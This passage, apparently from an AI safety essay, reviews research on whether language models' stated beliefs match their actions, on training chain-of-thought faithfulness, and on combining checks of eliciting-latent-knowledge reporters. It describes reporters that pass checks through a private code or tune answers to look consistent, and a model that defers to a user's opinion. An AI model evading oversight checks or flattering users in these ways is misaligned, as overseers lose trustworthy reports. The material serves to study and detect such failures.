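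Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. A model might have to act if the event's probability was above 20%, treat a missed event as four times as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one otherwise. At probability *p*, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.2. A model that gives the event a probability of 0.3 should therefore act in all three versions.

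Smolin and Wilder treated the belief, *z*, as hidden, and assumed that a higher belief always makes a model more likely to act:

logit P(act) = α + β logit(*z*), with β above zero

Here, logit means the log odds, and α and β are fitted separately for each type of decision. The researchers inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses to two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

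In the best models, the probability stated in answer to a single question achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other responses. (The comparison counts only performance above chance, which is 50%. If the inferred belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87%, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%.) The stated probability was much less predictive in weak models. Weaker models also often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was framed as a bet, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

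The researchers also measure *z* on the scale of the model's stated probabilities. A model that always reported half its real probability could still be very predictable, but it would seem to act too readily, because it would start acting at a stated 10% when its instructions said 20%. The strongest model's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is good evidence against this kind of consistent misreporting.

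A model's decisions and reports can be consistent with each other because both follow the listener. If a model says the diamond is safe and also recommends against calling the police, it may believe the diamond is safe, or it may be telling the owner what to think and do on the basis of the footage. The models in this study had no hidden source to report on, so the results can't separate these possibilities. The results also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

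Testers should take the report and the decision from the same run. Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from two of the models, then asked for a probability several times after each one. The line of reasoning accounted for roughly half the variation in the answers. A report from one run may therefore differ from a decision in another simply because the model reasoned differently.

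### When an agent knows better

A mismatch between words and actions doesn't show that the words are false. Someone who says smoking is dangerous and then lights a cigarette may be sincere.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three decisions they chose as illustrations, the model tried to walk into a wall. When they asked it about the same grid, it correctly reported that this direction was blocked. A tester who inferred the model's belief from its move would have wrongly concluded that the report was false.

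Three decisions out of 3,194 can't show how common this is. The reports also came from running the model again, so the model may have worked out only when asked that the way was blocked. In that case, the report would be correct without describing what had guided the move.

For the full set of decisions, Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs with probes and its preferences from its choices. Their "belief-action gap" is the expected value, given those beliefs, that the model loses by not taking the best action. In a simplified version, suppose an open cell is worth 1 and a wall 0. If the model gives the left-hand cell a 0.1 chance of being open and the right-hand cell a 0.8 chance, going left produces a gap of 0.7.

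The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. But the probes' exact accuracy at locating the model in the grid also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1% on unseen states, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the model representing its position more accurately. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the estimates of the model's preferences. After reasoning, these estimates correctly predicted only 45.2% of its moves in unseen states, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

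In the vault example, a mismatch between report and action gives the engineers a reason to investigate, but they would need other evidence to decide which of the two reflects the latent belief. If the predictor only forecasts, they can compare the report with its forecasts for other sensors. Bad decision-making is then less likely to explain a mismatch.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Counterfactual simulation tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model would do if the input changed. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns this test into a training method for the reasoning that models write before they answer.

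In one version, the prompt contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that makes this prediction correct. The model can still defer to professors, as long as its reasoning makes clear when it does. After training, one model concluded that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion.

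Another simulator received only the answer, which helped show how much the reasoning contributed. Before training, the simulator that received the reasoning identified 12% of the answers that the cue had changed on one set of logic questions. Training raised this to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method gained about 35 points on a score that combines both kinds of accuracy.

The gains were much smaller when the changed inputs were general variations on a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. Accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, the simulator that never saw the reasoning improved too, so the improvement came from more consistent answers. Training also did little for cues against an answer, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the cues and the general variations. A model trained to report one kind of influence on its answers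 may therefore still fail to report other kinds.

A reporter could face a similar test. If it reports a swap, a reader should be able to anticipate the predictor's forecast that a jeweller would find a fake. The choice of question matters, though. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters for helping a person to predict the future video and concluded that a human simulator would do better than a direct translator. If the diamond has been swapped for a fake, a person who hears that it is safe will correctly predict a diamond on film, while a person who hears about a theft may expect an empty pedestal. The test therefore needs questions whose answers depend on the hidden facts, and people have to think of them.

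### Combining checks

Passing several checks is strong evidence only if an unfaithful reporter that passes one would often fail another. Suppose that half of all reporters are faithful, that a faithful one passes any given check 95% of the time, and that an unfaithful one passes 30% of the time. A reporter that passes a single check then has a 76% chance of being faithful. If the results of three checks are independent for each kind of reporter, passing all three raises this to

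0.5 × 0.95³ / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.30³) ≈ 97%

But if any unfaithful reporter that passes one check passes them all, the figure is about 74%, no better than for a single check.

Engineers should therefore choose checks with different weaknesses. Disagreement items depend on people knowing the answer, and a comparison of two nearly identical plans depends on people seeing the trick in one of them. A best-inference reporter could pass both and still miss a swap that relies on unknown physics. Checks that reconstruct the activations don't need people to understand the swap, but a reporter can pass them by using a private code. Comparing the report with the predictor's other forecasts might expose the code, because a reader who took the report literally would predict those forecasts wrongly.

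A check becomes weaker evidence once engineers use it in training, because the reporter may have learned to pass that particular check. This is how training for consistency can produce a reporter that adjusts its answers to look consistent. Engineers who train a reporter for consistency should set aside at least one unrelated check, such as the comparison with behaviour, and not use it to train reporters or to choose between them.
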